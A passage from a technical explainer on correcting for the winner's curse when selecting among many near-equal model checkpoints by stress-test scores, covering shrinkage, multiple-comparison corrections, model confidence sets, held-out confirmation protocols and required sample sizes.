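When the treatments were equally good, shrinkage and bootstrap corrections reduced the typical error. At gaps of 0.2 to 0.5 between treatments, the best method was often either shrinkage or no correction, depending on sample size and noise. At a gap of 0.8, the uncorrected score was best on every measure. The better treatment nearly always won at that gap, so little inflation remained and the correction mostly added noise.

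Xu and colleagues found the same with two models tested on 500 tasks. When the models were half a point apart, their correction reduced the average inflation from 1.2 points to 0.2. When they were 10 points apart, the inflation was less than 0.01 points, but the correction still subtracted 0.18. With a smaller resample of 41 tasks, it subtracted 0.82.

Small resamples overcorrected badly in Berman and colleagues' simulations, even when the treatments were nearly tied. This appears to contradict the other paper, but the formula they print leaves out the multiplication by √(m/N). Without that step, the correction is the inflation of a much smaller test, so their result does not count against the full procedure.

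Correcting the winner's score is clearly worthwhile for fifty near-equal seeds tested on 500 items. Under the normal model, the typical error of the raw score is about 3.0 points, and shrinkage reduces it to about 1.5, even allowing for uncertainty about the reliability. With 5,000 items, the typical error is about 0.7 points before correction and 0.5 after, so the team could reasonably skip the correction.

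The extra noise matters most when the team is deciding whether to replace an existing model. Berman and colleagues point out that a correction can add so much variance that the team can no longer be confident the winner is an improvement. The team may then be unable to decide, even if its forecast is accurate on average.

### Related items

All these methods assume that the items are independent, but stress-test items often are not. Suppose a team fills in each of 50 templates ten ways, and a candidate that passes one version of a template passes them all. The 500 items then provide only 50 independent tests.

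This can make luck look like quality. If the 50 candidates are equally good, luck with the templates gives their scores a variance of 20. Applying Jordan's formula as if the 500 items were independent gives a luck variance of only 2. The estimated reliability is therefore 0.9, and shrinkage keeps nine-tenths of a lead that would disappear on new templates. The team can avoid this by averaging the results within each template and treating the 50 averages as its items. For the bootstrap, it should resample whole templates.

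Xu and colleagues tested how much such grouping matters. The tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from 12 code repositories. When they let all tasks from the same repository vary together, the correction for first place rose only from 1.12 to 1.16 points. On Tau2 telecom, which has three types of customer problem, the same change raised it from 0.18 to 1.05 points. Three groups are too few for a reliable estimate, but the jump shows that a correction can be small only because the tasks are assumed to be independent.

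### Missing candidates and earlier tuning

The corrections also need the scores of every candidate the team tried. Suppose the team in the worked case kept only its ten best results and discarded the other 40. The average of those ten is about 82.4%. Even if shrinkage lowered the winner's score all the way to this average, it would still be more than a point above the winner's average true score of 81.3%. The bootstrap fails for a similar reason, since it can only repeat the selection among the candidates in the table.

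The corrections also cannot remove the bias that comes from tuning the training recipe on the same stress items, because comparing the candidates with one another cannot reveal an error they all share. Xu and colleagues list selective reporting and repeated tuning to a benchmark among the biases their correction does not cover.

In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) study this problem for programs that search for better prompts. They argue that the useful quantity is how well the whole procedure of tuning and then deploying would do on new data, and that the best score from the search does not measure this. In tests of eleven open-weight models on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, they found that reporting the winner's score could overstate performance and change the conclusion about whether a tuned prompt was better than the default.

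SIREN, a remedy for the winner's curse, needs items that the search never used. It fixes the shortlist of prompts, then repeatedly splits the new items into two parts, using one to weight the prompts and the other to score them. It reports the average score of the weighted mixture, with an interval that accounts for noise in both the weights and the scores.

That result may not describe the top prompt. In the main experiments, each prompt's weight is proportional to e raised to its score, where scores run from 0 to 1. A prompt that scores 84% therefore gets only 4% more weight than one that scores 80%. For the 50 seeds in the worked case, this weighting would give an estimate of about 80%, the group's average quality, instead of the winner's 81.3%. Lowering the method's *temperature* would put more weight on the top scorers and bring the estimate closer to the winner's true score.

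## What do multiple-comparison corrections guarantee?

A multiple-comparison correction limits how often a team makes a false claim about its candidates, however many it tests, by requiring stronger evidence for each claim. It does not reduce the inflation in the winner's observed score or make the best candidate easier to find.

### A deployment bar that luck can clear

Suppose a team will deploy a model only if it scores at least 83% on the 500 stress items, and all 50 candidates have a true score of 80%, so none should pass. A candidate needs 415 correct answers and averages 400, so its chance of passing is about 5%. If the candidates' errors were independent, the chance that at least one of the 50 passed would be 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92%.

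In the worked case, the shared error gives any two candidates' scores a correlation of 0.06/0.16, or 0.375. Under the normal model, the chance that at least one candidate passes is about 57%. An average of 2.5 candidates pass whether or not the errors are correlated, but correlated errors concentrate the passes on easy stress sets, which leaves more sets that no candidate passes.

The problem remains when the candidates' true scores differ. With a spread of 1 point, the winner passes the threshold about three-quarters of the time, but its true score is above 83% only about 2% of the time.

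### Two ways to count false claims

Passing a candidate means claiming that its true score is above the bar. The *family-wise error rate* is the probability of making at least one false claim across the group. It is 57% in the example with 50 equal candidates. *Controlling the False Discovery Rate* (Benjamini and Hochberg, 1995) introduced the *false discovery rate*, which is the expected share of claims that are false. The share counts as zero when there are no claims.

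If no candidate truly clears the bar, any claim that one does is false, and the two rates are equal. The rates differ when some candidates do clear it. Suppose 20 candidates pass and 19 of them truly clear the bar. Only 5% of the team's claims are false, but the team has still made a false claim.

The family-wise rate suits a team that will deploy one model, because a mostly correct list doesn't help if the deployed model is one of the errors. Benjamini and Hochberg give a similar example of when this rate matters, in which a study compares several new treatments with a standard and chooses one from those that appear better. They recommend the false discovery rate for screening, where a few false leads are tolerable because a second phase will check them. That rate would therefore suit a team drawing up a shortlist to test on a confirmation set.

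### Bonferroni, Holm and the maximum statistic

The *Bonferroni correction* divides the allowed error rate by the number of claims. To keep the family-wise rate at 5% with 50 candidates, the team tests each one at 0.1%. The chance of at least one error can't exceed the sum of the individual chances, so the guarantee holds no matter how the candidates' errors are related.

The correction can also produce a lower bound for each true score. An ordinary one-sided 95% bound is the observed score minus 1.64 standard errors, a margin of 2.9 points in the worked case. Bonferroni replaces 1.64 with 3.09, which widens the margin to 5.5 points.

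*Holm's method* tests the candidates in order of p-value, smallest first. A candidate's p-value is the probability of a result at least as good as its own if its true score were only at the bar. The method compares the smallest p-value with 5%/50, the next with 5%/49, and so on, and stops at the first failure. The lecture notes *High-dimensional inference* state that it has the same family-wise guarantee as Bonferroni. Holm's method can approve more candidates, but its first step is the Bonferroni test. When all the scores are equally noisy, the winner has the smallest p-value, so it passes Holm's method only if it also passes Bonferroni.

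Fifteen p-values that Benjamini and Hochberg took from a trial of two heart-attack treatments show how the methods differ. The four smallest were 0.0001, 0.0004, 0.0019 and 0.0095, the last for a reduction in deaths. Bonferroni's threshold is 0.05/15, or 0.0033, so it accepts the first three results but not the reduction in deaths. Holm's method also stops after three, because its fourth threshold is 0.05/12, or 0.0042. The Benjamini-Hochberg method finds the largest rank *i* whose p-value is at most 0.05 × *i*/15 and accepts everything up to that rank. Its fourth threshold is 0.0133, so it also accepts the reduction in deaths. Their proof that this method controls the false discovery rate assumes independent test statistics, but candidates tested on the same stress set have dependent ones.

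As Finner, Tang and colleagues (2020), in *Partitioning for Confidence Sets, Confident Directions, and Decision Paths*, point out, Holm's method ignores correlation between the test statistics. The *maximum-statistic* method uses it. A team can estimate the correlation's effect with a bootstrap:

1. Draw 500 items, as in the ordinary bootstrap.
2. For each candidate, subtract its score on the full stress set from its score on the draw, and divide by its standard error.
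3. Record the largest of the 50 results.
4. Repeat several thousand times and find the value that 95% of these maxima do not exceed. Use it in place of 1.64.

When the candidates' errors are highly correlated, the largest one is not much larger than the error of a single candidate, so the method can use a smaller margin. The table applies each margin to the winner's average observed score of 83.9%.

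| Method | Standard errors subtracted | Margin | Lower bound for the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 1.64 | 2.9 points | 81.0% |
| Maximum statistic | 2.97 | 5.3 points | 78.6% |
| Bonferroni | 3.09 | 5.5 points | 78.4% |

The uncorrected bound is higher than the winner's true score about 40% of the time instead of the intended 5%. Accounting for the correlation between candidates reduces the margin by only 0.2 points, because the correlation is a modest 0.375. If each pair of candidates differed in correctness on only 3.2% of items, the correlation would be 0.9 and the maximum-statistic margin would fall to about 4.1 points, while Bonferroni's would stay at 5.5.

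### A fixed bar, an incumbent and the other candidates

The size of the correction depends on what the team wants to claim. If the team compares each of the 50 candidates with a fixed threshold, it makes 50 claims, each affected by the full error in that candidate's score, including the error shared by all candidates.

A team might instead want to show that a candidate beats the *incumbent*, the model already in use. If the incumbent answers the same 500 items, the shared error cancels, but the incumbent's luck now affects all 50 comparisons. If exactly one of the two models is correct on 20% of items in each comparison, each difference in score has a standard error of 2.0 points. This is slightly more than the 1.8 points for a fixed bar, because the incumbent's score is uncertain too.

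Comparing the candidates with one another can involve many more claims. Fifty candidates form 1,225 pairs, and either member of a pair could be the better one. A team that only wants to know which candidates could be the best only needs to ask, for each candidate, whether any of the other 49 is better.

| Claim | Comparisons | Bonferroni margin | Maximum-statistic margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| A candidate beats a fixed bar | 50 | 5.5 points | 5.3 points |
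| A candidate beats the incumbent | 50 | 6.2 points | 5.8 points |
| A given candidate is not the best | 49 | 6.2 points | 5.8 points |
| One member of any pair beats the other | 1,225, in either direction | 8.2 points | 8.0 points |

The procedure in the third row needs no further correction for testing all 50 candidates. Finner and colleagues explain that if there are no ties, exactly one of the hypotheses "candidate 1 is the best", "candidate 2 is the best" and so on is true. The procedure can therefore wrongly reject only that one. *Where Does the Union Bound Go?* (2026) finds the same logic in algorithms that search for the best of K options. The proofs for these algorithms fix the true best option and add up the chances that each of the other K − 1 appears to beat it.

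### Multiple comparisons with the best

Hsu (1984), in *Constrained Simultaneous Confidence Intervals for Multiple Comparisons with the Best*, turned this comparison into a set of intervals, one for each candidate. Each interval estimates the gap between the candidate's true score and the highest true score among the others. A positive gap means the candidate is the best.

Each interval starts as the observed gap plus or minus the margin. The method then changes a positive lower end or a negative upper end to zero. *Identifying Key Influencers using an Egocentric Network-based Randomized Design* (2025) explains, for groups in an experiment, that a lower end of zero marks a group as the best and an upper end of zero marks it as not the best.

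Suppose the top two candidates score 84% and 83%, another scores 77%, and the margin is 5.8 points. The winner's observed gap is +1, so its interval runs from −4.8 to +6.8. It could be the best or nearly 5 points worse than the best. The candidate at 77% has an observed gap of −7 and an interval from −12.8 to 0, which rules it out as the best.

A candidate must lead the runner-up by more than 5.8 points to be declared the best. In the worked case, the average lead is 0.7 points, so the method will almost never identify a single best candidate. It rules out candidates more than 5.8 points behind the winner, which leaves about 42 of the 50. With 5,000 items, about 16 would remain.

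Hsu designed his intervals for treatments tested on separate groups of people. They also work for candidates that share a stress set if the candidates' own errors are independent and about equally large, and if the team uses these errors in place of the total errors.

### The model confidence set

Hansen, Lunde and Nason (2011), in *The Model Confidence Set*, also return a group of candidates, but they find it by elimination:

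1. Test whether all the remaining candidates could have the same true score.
2. If the test rejects this, remove the candidate with the worst result and return to step 1.
3. If it does not, stop. The remaining candidates form the *model confidence set*.

In one version, each remaining candidate's shortfall from the group's average is divided by its standard error, and the largest result is the test statistic. A bootstrap estimates how large that statistic would be if the candidates were equally good. The candidate with the largest result is the one to remove.

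With large samples, a 95% set contains every truly best candidate at least 95% of the time. Errors do not accumulate over the repeated tests because the procedure tends to remove weaker candidates first, so a best candidate is at serious risk only when no weaker ones remain. The procedure also stops at the first test that finds no difference.

The set can be large. Hansen and colleagues compared 40 simulated models on 250 observations and built 90% sets. When all the models were equally good, the average set contained about 39 of them. In another test, the models were evenly spaced in performance, and the best and worst were 0.32 standard deviations of a single observation apart, which would be about 13 percentage points for right-or-wrong items at 80% accuracy. The average set still contained 25 models when their errors were uncorrelated, 19 at a correlation of 0.5 and 6 at 0.95. The sets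 contained the best model about 98% of the time.

Correlation helped this much because the simulation held the gaps between models fixed. When models trained from different seeds make similar mistakes, the true gaps between them are usually smaller too, so correlation may help less.

Hansen and colleagues consider a large set a strength of the method, because it reflects how little the data can distinguish between candidates. For a team choosing a seed, a set of 40 candidates means the stress test gives little reason to prefer the winner to the others. The team could choose among them by cost, speed or another stress test. It shouldn't describe them as equally good, since the set can contain clearly worse candidates that the data didn't identify.

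The team can include the incumbent in the comparison. If the procedure removes the incumbent, that is evidence that at least one candidate is better. If it stays, the evidence for a switch is weak. A team that checks the results after each new batch of items needs a different version of the procedure. *Sequential model confidence sets* (2024) extends the method to data that arrive over time.

### A lower bound for the chosen model

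Rink and Brannath (2023), in *Post-Selection Confidence Bounds for Prediction Performance*, apply the maximum-statistic idea to choosing a model and reporting its performance on the same data. They score several promising models on a separate evaluation set, choose the top scorer and correct the lower confidence bound on its performance to account for that choice. The standard advice is instead to choose one model on validation data and score only that model on the evaluation set.

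Their method, *multiplicity-adjusted bootstrap tilting*, needs only each model's predictions and the correct answers:

1. Resample the evaluation items many times, and calculate every model's score on each resample.
2. Convert each score to its percentile among that model's own resampled scores, and record the highest percentile in each resample.
3. Find the value that 95% of these highest percentiles do not exceed. For 50 unrelated models, this would be about the 99.9th percentile.
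4. Reweight the items so that the winner appears to have a lower true score. Keep lowering it until the winner's actual score would fall at the percentile from step 3. That lower true score is the bound.

If all the bounds hold together 95% of the time, the bound for the chosen model holds at least that often, however the team picks it, even after looking at every score. Rink (2025), in *Confidence Limits for Prediction Performance*, proves that a slightly modified version of these bounds reaches the intended coverage as the evaluation set grows.

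Rink and Brannath tested the method on lasso classifiers, which are linear models with a penalty that removes weak input features. In each simulation, they trained 100 versions with different penalty strengths. For accuracy, they used 200 or 400 observations and reserved a quarter of them, only 50 or 100, for evaluation. They also tested AUC, a measure of how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones, with 100 or 150 evaluation items. The data came from a simple source with 10 useful features out of 1,000 and a more complex one with nonlinear effects and some wrong labels. They measured true performance on another 20,000 observations and ran each setting 5,000 times.

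The main comparison was between the usual procedure, which evaluated only the model with the best cross-validation score, and a new one, which evaluated every model within one standard error of that score and then chose again.

- **Coverage:** across all the simulations, the new bounds reached the intended 95% in most settings, and their coverage varied less than that of the other methods. They were somewhat too cautious in the simpler settings. For AUC, the widely used DeLong bound for a single model was too high too often.
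- **Tightness:** this is the distance from the lower bound to the true performance. For accuracy, the new bounds were slightly tighter than the single-model bounds. For AUC, the ordinary single-model tilting bound was tighter. Rink and Brannath draw no final conclusion.
- **Quality of the chosen model:** the new procedure chose slightly better models, mainly in the smaller samples.

On a real dataset of breast tumours, the two procedures gave almost the same bound. The single-model procedure chose a model with 96.0% accuracy on 175 evaluation cases and gave a tilting bound of 92.9%. The new procedure also chose a model with 96.0% accuracy and gave a bound of 92.8%. A standard correction that ignores correlation, applied to the same tilting method, gave 91.3%. The competing models differed only in penalty strength and had nearly identical scores, which probably explains why the new procedure's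 correction lowered the bound so little.

That result may be too optimistic for 50 seeds that differ on 20% of stress items. Rink and Brannath's procedure also benefits from using other data to discard weak models before the evaluation, and ordinary validation scores may be a poor way to choose which seeds to discard.

### What the corrections leave unchanged

Subtracting the same margin from every candidate's score does not change their order, so the team deploys the same model. Its score of 83.9% is still inflated, and the Bonferroni bound of 78.4% is too low to serve as a forecast because it is almost 3 points below the winner's average true score. To forecast the true score, the team needs a method such as shrinkage.

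The correction also makes it harder to show that a good candidate clears the 83% bar. With the margins above, a candidate must score about 85.9% without a correction, or 88.5% with Bonferroni. A candidate with a true score of 88% would pass the uncorrected test 93% of the time but the corrected test only 37% of the time.

### Are the corrections too conservative?

The objection is partly right. Bonferroni protects claims about all 50 candidates, though the team may care about only one. In the worked case, the Bonferroni bound exceeds the winner's true score only about 2% of the time, so it is more cautious than a 5% limit requires. The zoom and conditional intervals can be much narrower when the winner is far ahead, but they rarely help when the seeds score nearly the same.

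*Locally minimax optimal confidence sets for the best model* (2025) calls Bonferroni "notoriously conservative" when there are many candidates, and describes an alternative that uses half the data to eliminate candidates and the other half to compute bounds for those that remain. Halving the number of items makes each bound wider by a factor of √2, but the correction covers fewer models. With 500 stress items and a Bonferroni correction in the second half, the margin falls below 5.5 points only if three or fewer candidates remain. A method that keeps every plausible best candidate would keep far more than three of these seeds.

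Whether the caution is worthwhile depends on the consequences of a false claim. If the bar is a safety requirement, a 57% chance that at least one model passes when all of them fall short is unacceptable. If every candidate is already acceptable and the team just has to deploy one, it can choose the top scorer without proving anything, so it doesn't need a correction.

### Which candidates count

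The correction should count every candidate whose stress-set results could have affected the choice. A candidate that the team dropped after 100 of the 500 items still counts, because the team would have kept it if it had scored well on those items. A candidate that scored badly last month and was then deleted also counts.

The team need not correct for candidates it discarded without using the stress results, such as those whose training failed or those ruled out by validation data that share no items with the stress set. Rink and Brannath likewise correct only for the models that reach the evaluation set. If validation data reduced 50 candidates to 10 before the stress test, the Bonferroni margin would fall from 5.5 to 4.6 points.

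A team can't get the same reduction by scoring all 50 models on the stress set and correcting only for the top ten. If all 50 had a true score of 80%, correcting for only ten would make the winner's bound too high about 13% of the time instead of at most 5%. Hansen and colleagues likewise note that a model confidence set gives no information about models left out of the comparison.

The Bonferroni margin grows slowly, so counting every candidate widens it only a little. Going from 50 candidates to 200 raises it from 5.5 to 6.2 points. A team that has lost count can therefore use a high estimate.

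## How should a held-out confirmation set be used?

A team should keep its confirmation set out of every decision about the candidates, then score the winner on it once. That score is right on average, whatever the seeds are like, but the team has fewer items to use in choosing the winner. In the worked case, splitting the 500 items in half lowers the expected true gain from 1.3 points to 1.0 and gives the winner's confirmed score a standard error of 2.5 points.

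### Why the confirmed score is unbiased

Once the team has picked a winner W from the selection set, W is simply a fixed model. The confirmation items had no influence on the choice, so W gets a randomly drawn one right with a probability equal to its true score. Whichever candidate wins, therefore,

average of confirmed(W), given the selection results = true(W).

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, note that this argument requires the model to be independent of the held-out data. They add that teams usually reuse a holdout set, and that each reuse can break this independence.

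The argument doesn't require a normal distribution, an estimate of reliability or a complete list of candidates. It holds even if the team spent months tuning its recipe on the selection items or threw away the scores of 40 candidates. Shrinkage and the bootstrap fail in both cases.

A shrunken score based on all 500 items is a more accurate forecast than the confirmed score, with a typical error of about 1.5 points instead of 2.5. This is true only if the normal model roughly holds and the items are fresh. A team with a new stress set and a full table of results could reasonably prefer the shrunken score.

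### Dividing a fixed stock of items

With n selection items, each candidate's own error has a standard deviation of √(1,000/n) points, so the expected true gain from choosing among 50 candidates is 2.25/√(1 + 1,000/n) points. The remaining items determine the margin of error on the winner's confirmed score.

| Selection items | Confirmation items | Expected true gain | 95% margin on the confirmed score |
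|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 400 | 0.7 points | ±3.9 points |
| 250 | 250 | 1.0 points | ±5.0 points |
| 400 | 100 | 1.2 points | ±7.8 points |
| 500 | 0 | 1.3 points | no confirmed score |

If every candidate is acceptable and the team only wants the best one, it should use all 500 items to choose. If it has to quote a figure that others will rely on, it should reserve most of them for confirmation. Even all 500 would be too few for a margin of ±3 points, which requires about 680 confirmation items.

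Rink and Brannath describe the same dilemma for prediction models in general, and note that it is hardest when data are scarce. With 5,000 items it nearly disappears, because an even split would lower the expected gain only from 2.1 points to 1.9, and the confirmed score would have a standard error of 0.8 points. Hu and Tang's select-then-confirm rule had only eight items in each half, too few for either selection or confirmation.

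### The protocol

1. Finish training. Write down the list of candidates, the metric and the bar that a model must clear.
2. Divide the items, and store the confirmation set where nobody who trains or chooses models can score anything on it.
3. Score every candidate on the selection set, choose one and record the choice.
4. Score that candidate on the confirmation set, once.
5. Report the confirmed score with its interval, whether or not it clears the bar, and say how many candidates there were.

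Suppose the winner gets 203 of 250 confirmation items right. Its confirmed score is 81.2%, with a 95% interval from 76.4% to 86.0%. If the required score was 80%, the team can't claim that the model meets it, because the one-sided lower bound is 77.1%.

The first step matters because changing the metric is another selection. A team that sees a poor average and switches to accuracy on some subgroup has picked the better of two scores that both depend partly on chance. The fifth step matters because publishing only good results is also a selection. If ten teams follow the rest of the protocol but only those with good results publish them, the published scores are inflated.

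Averaging the winner's two scores would use all 500 items, but the result would still be inflated. In the worked case, the pooled score would be 83.0% on average, which is 2 points too high.

### Splitting related items

A random split works only if the items are independent. In the earlier example of 50 templates with ten versions each, a candidate that passes one version passes them all. Suppose all 50 candidates have a true score of 80% and the team puts five versions of every template in each half. Every candidate then gets the same score on both halves. The winner averages about 90% on both the selection set and the confirmation set, but it would average 80% on new templates.

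Splitting by template avoids this. With 25 whole templates in each half, the winner averages about 94% on the selection set and 80% on the confirmation set. The confirmed score now has a standard error of 8 points if the team calculates it from template averages. Treating the 250 versions as independent would give only 2.5 points.

The same applies to several photographs of one patient, several questions about one document, or paraphrases of one prompt. The right grouping depends on the claim. To forecast accuracy on new patients at the same hospital, the team should keep each patient's photographs together. To forecast accuracy at a new hospital, it should keep each hospital's patients together, and a stress set from three hospitals will then give only a very rough estimate. Near-duplicates that nobody labelled as such are harder to handle, so it is worth searching for very similar items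 before the split.

### Confirming one candidate or several

If the team confirms only one candidate, it can't recover from a poor choice. In the worked case, the winner on 250 items is on average about 1.2 points worse than the best of the 50 candidates. Westphal (2019), in *Model Selection and Evaluation in Supervised Machine Learning*, accepts that strictly separating choosing from testing is valid but objects that it is inflexible, because a team usually can't correct a flawed choice without compromising the statistics.

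Westphal and Brannath (2020), in *Evaluation of multiple prediction models*, propose sending several promising candidates to the confirmation set and making the final choice there. This brings back the winner's curse, so they correct for it with the maximum-statistic method. To get a corrected score with the same method, they subtract the error that the luckiest candidate exceeds half the time, rather than the one it exceeds 5% of the time. The corrected score is then too high at most about half the time.

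They tested the idea on simulated medical-style data. In each run they trained 100 logistic regression models that differed in how strongly they penalised large or numerous coefficients, ranked them by cross-validation on 200 or 400 cases, and evaluated some of them on 100 to 800 new cases. Under one rule they evaluated only the top model, and under another they evaluated every model whose cross-validation score was within one standard error of the top score, typically about eight models. They ran each setting 5,000 times.

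With the one-standard-error rule, the chance of proving that the final model cleared the bar rose by up to 10%, and the final model was slightly better on average. Evaluating all 100 models usually did worse than evaluating one, because the correction was larger and weak models remained candidates. With only around 100 evaluation cases, the method's rate of false claims rose as high as 10% instead of the intended 5%.

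*Improving Model Selection by Employing the Test Data* (Westphal and Brannath, 2019) extended the comparison to candidates from four learning algorithms. *Simulation Study* (Westphal, 2019) gives the detailed results from 72,000 runs with 40, 100 or 200 candidates. When the confirmation set was as large as the validation set, testing several models on it improved the final accuracy by 0.5 to 1 point. The chance of proving that a good model was good enough rose by up to 20%. Final accuracy was highest when about 10 to 15 candidates went on to the confirmation set. Without the correction, declaring success whenever the top score exceeded the required threshold produced false claims in up to half of the runs.

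Some of this advantage may not carry over to seeds. Westphal and Brannath retrained the shortlisted models on the training and validation data combined, so the validation scores came from slightly different models than the ones they tested. A team choosing among finished seeds scores the same models both times.

The normal model allows a more direct comparison. The table shows how three strategies perform in the worked case, with 50 candidates and 500 items. The lower bound is the average one-sided 95% bound on the chosen model's true score.

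| Strategy | Expected true gain | Average lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| Choose on 250 items, confirm the winner on 250 | 1.0 points | 76.8% |
| Shortlist ten on 250 items, choose among them on the other 250 | 1.2 points | 77.7% |
| Choose among all 50 on all 500 items, with no split | 1.3 points | 78.6% |

Confirming a single winner performs worst on both measures. Correcting for 50 candidates is a smaller loss than giving up half the items. But the third strategy is valid only if nobody has used any of the 500 items before. If the team developed its training recipe on the selection items, only the first two strategies are available, and the shortlist is better. However, the raw score of the shortlist's final choice is inflated again, by about 2.8 points here, so the team must report the corrected score. A single confirmed winner needs no correction and is easier to explain.

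Evaluating a shortlist on the held-out set, instead of only the top-scoring model, can find a better model. Westphal and Brannath trained models to detect abnormal states in 1,594 fetal heart-rate recordings and evaluated eight of them on 532 later recordings. The model with the best cross-validation score, 93.5%, scored only 72.9% on the later recordings, the lowest of the eight. The highest score was 79.5%, or 78.7% after correction. That was still below the 80% threshold, but a team that had evaluated only the model with the best cross-validation score would have been deciding whether to deploy a clearly weaker one. This is a single dataset, and conditions had evidently changed between the two periods.

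### When the winner fails

Suppose the winner misses the bar on the confirmation set, and the team tries the runner-up on the same items, then the third candidate, and so on until one passes. If every candidate's true score is exactly at the bar, the first has a 5% chance of passing by luck. Under the normal model, with the same correlation between candidates as in the worked case, the chance that at least one passes is about 13% after three attempts and 28% after ten.

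Using a new confirmation set for each attempt wouldn't solve this. Ten attempts on ten separate sets would have a 40% chance of at least one false pass, because the candidates' sampling errors would no longer be shared. Either way, the team needs to correct for the number of attempts. If it allows for ten attempts in advance, a Bonferroni correction widens the margin on 250 items from 4.2 points to 6.5.

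Counting the comparisons becomes harder when the team reacts to a failure by training new candidates. Dwork and colleagues call this kind of analysis *adaptive* because later models depend on earlier results from the same data. One of their methods is to count how many different histories the feedback could have produced. If the feedback can be written in k bits, there are at most 2^k histories, and the team can apply a Bonferroni correction for all of them.

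The correction needed for reusing a held-out set depends on how much the team learns from each attempt. If the team learns only "fail" after each attempt and stops at the first pass, it can reach the fifth attempt only by failing four times. The fifth candidate is then as good as fixed in advance, so dividing the 5% error rate by the planned number of attempts is enough, even if the team retrained in between. If the team sees the exact score out of 250 each time, there are 251⁴, or about 4 billion, possible histories before the fifth attempt, and a worst-case correction for all of them would need a margin of roughly 17 points. Few teams would exploit the scores that thoroughly, but it is still safest to have someone else run the test and report only whether the model passed. Dwork and colleagues' *SparseValidate* builds on the same idea by answering only yes-or-no questions about the held-out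 data.

### Thresholdout and the Ladder

*Thresholdout*, their other method, lets a team ask many more questions by revealing the held-out score only when there is something to correct. In the setting of stress tests, with the selection set in the role of training data, it works as follows:

1. The team submits a candidate, and a program calculates its score on both sets.
2. The program compares the gap between the two scores with a threshold, adding some random noise to the comparison.
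3. If the gap is below the threshold, the program only confirms that the selection score holds up.
4. If the gap is above it, the program returns the confirmation score with random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. When the budget runs out, the team needs a new set.

(The paper's introduction describes the noisy score in the last step as the *training* score. This looks like a slip, since the team already knows that score.)

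The noise comes from *differential privacy*, a technique that limits how much any single item can affect an output. Anyone who sees the answers therefore learns too little about particular items to fit a model to them. Dwork and colleagues prove that, for independent items, the answers remain accurate even when each new candidate depends on earlier answers. The number of questions can grow exponentially with the number of held-out items n, provided that the number of large gaps grows no faster than n².

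Those growth rates leave out the constants, and 250 items are too few for the method to be much use. Even a candidate picked at random would show a gap of more than 4 points between two sets of that size about a quarter of the time. The winner, whose selection score is inflated by 4 points on average, would show such a gap about half the time. A 4-point threshold would therefore use up the budget quickly, and a much higher one would miss serious inflation. The method also requires that the team have access to the items only through the program.

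Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt designed the *Ladder* for competition leaderboards. It publishes only the best score so far. When a new candidate beats that score by more than a fixed step, the Ladder publishes the new score, rounded to a multiple of the step. Otherwise it keeps the old score, and the entrant learns only that the candidate was not a clear improvement. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) notes that the proof relies on everything the algorithm has revealed having a short description. The description is short because the published score can rise only a limited number of times.

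The Ladder guarantees that the published score stays close to the true score of the best candidate submitted so far. Apart from a logarithmic factor, the error bound shrinks with the cube root of the number of items, which is slower than the square root for a single test. Before any constants, the cube-root term is 16 percentage points for 250 items and 2.7 points for 50,000. The guarantee doesn't cover the scores of candidates that fail to improve on the leader, and a minimum improvement large enough to filter out luck would also hide the differences between most seeds.

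Both methods suit a large private stress set reused over many rounds of development. For a single choice among 50 seeds, planning the number of pass-or-fail attempts in advance is simpler and gives tighter margins.

### What confirmation cannot detect

Splitting a stress set leaves its faults in both parts. A scoring error that favours the winner during selection will also favour it on the confirmation set.

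Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) construct an extreme case in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*. They study decisions such as which city to settle a refugee in, where the records show only what happened in the chosen city. Analysts often use a model to predict the outcome of every alternative, and then use such a model both to choose a policy and to estimate its benefit.

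In the paper's simplest example, the decision is a setting between 0 and 1. The true benefit rises linearly from zero at 0 to a peak at t₀, then falls linearly to zero at 1. The analyst has unlimited data from randomly chosen settings and fits a line through the origin, whose slope is (1 + t₀)/2 times the peak benefit. If t₀ is 0.99, the line's typical error is about 6% of the peak, so it looks excellent on held-out data. But the line keeps rising, so the analyst picks a setting of 1, where the predicted benefit is 99.5% of the peak and the true benefit is zero.

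Splitting the data doesn't help, because a second line fitted to separate data is identical to the first and so confirms the same false prediction. The line is accurate almost everywhere, but the choice moves all future cases to the one small region where it is badly wrong. Bastani and colleagues prove a similar result for a model of the correct form whose fitting procedure shrinks its coefficients towards zero. They also simulated refugee matching in a world where no assignment policy could raise employment, and the model-based estimates still showed gains of around 60%.

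The case for a confirmation set still holds when the team can check the answers directly. Bastani and colleagues say that held-out data can measure a prediction model's accuracy, and that splitting the data is enough when the estimates are unbiased. Scoring fifty seeds against correct answers meets that condition. The problem arises when the team uses a substitute for the correct answers. Suppose an automated grader tends to accept fluent but wrong answers, and one seed produces more of them than the others. That seed will probably win on the selection set and do equally well on the confirmation set, and adding more items will only make the wrong result look more certain. To find the problem, the team would have to grade a sample of the answers by hand.

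Conditions of use can also change after the team collects its items. Westphal and Brannath saw the 20-point drop on the fetal recordings because they evaluated the models on later ones. A random split would have mixed early and late recordings in both parts, and the confirmed score would probably have been much higher than the model's score on the newest cases.

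## How many stress items are needed to separate near-equal candidates?

The number of stress items needed depends on the team's aim. In the worked case, with 50 candidates, a true spread of 1 point and 20% disagreement, it ranges from about 1,800 to about 100,000.

| Aim | Stress items |
|---|---|
| Keep the winner's average inflation below 1 point | 1,800 |
| Reach a reliability of 0.8 | 4,000 |
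| Detect a 1-point difference between two candidates | 15,700 |
| Choose a candidate within 1 point of the best, with 95% probability | 16,600 |
| Detect the gap between the best two candidates (0.4 points on average) | 100,000 |

### Telling two candidates apart

When two candidates answer the same items, the standard comparison is *McNemar's test*, which uses only the items that one candidate gets right and the other gets wrong. As *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) explains, the remaining items carry no information about which candidate is better.

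Let d be the share of items on which the candidates differ in correctness, and δ the difference between their true scores. The item-by-item difference has a variance of d − δ², so over n items the observed difference has a standard error of √((d − δ²)/n). A two-sided test at the 5% level requires an observed difference of at least 1.96 standard errors. For an 80% chance of reaching that threshold (the test's *power*), the true difference must lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond it. Setting δ equal to 2.80 standard errors gives

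n = 7.85 × (d − δ²) / δ².

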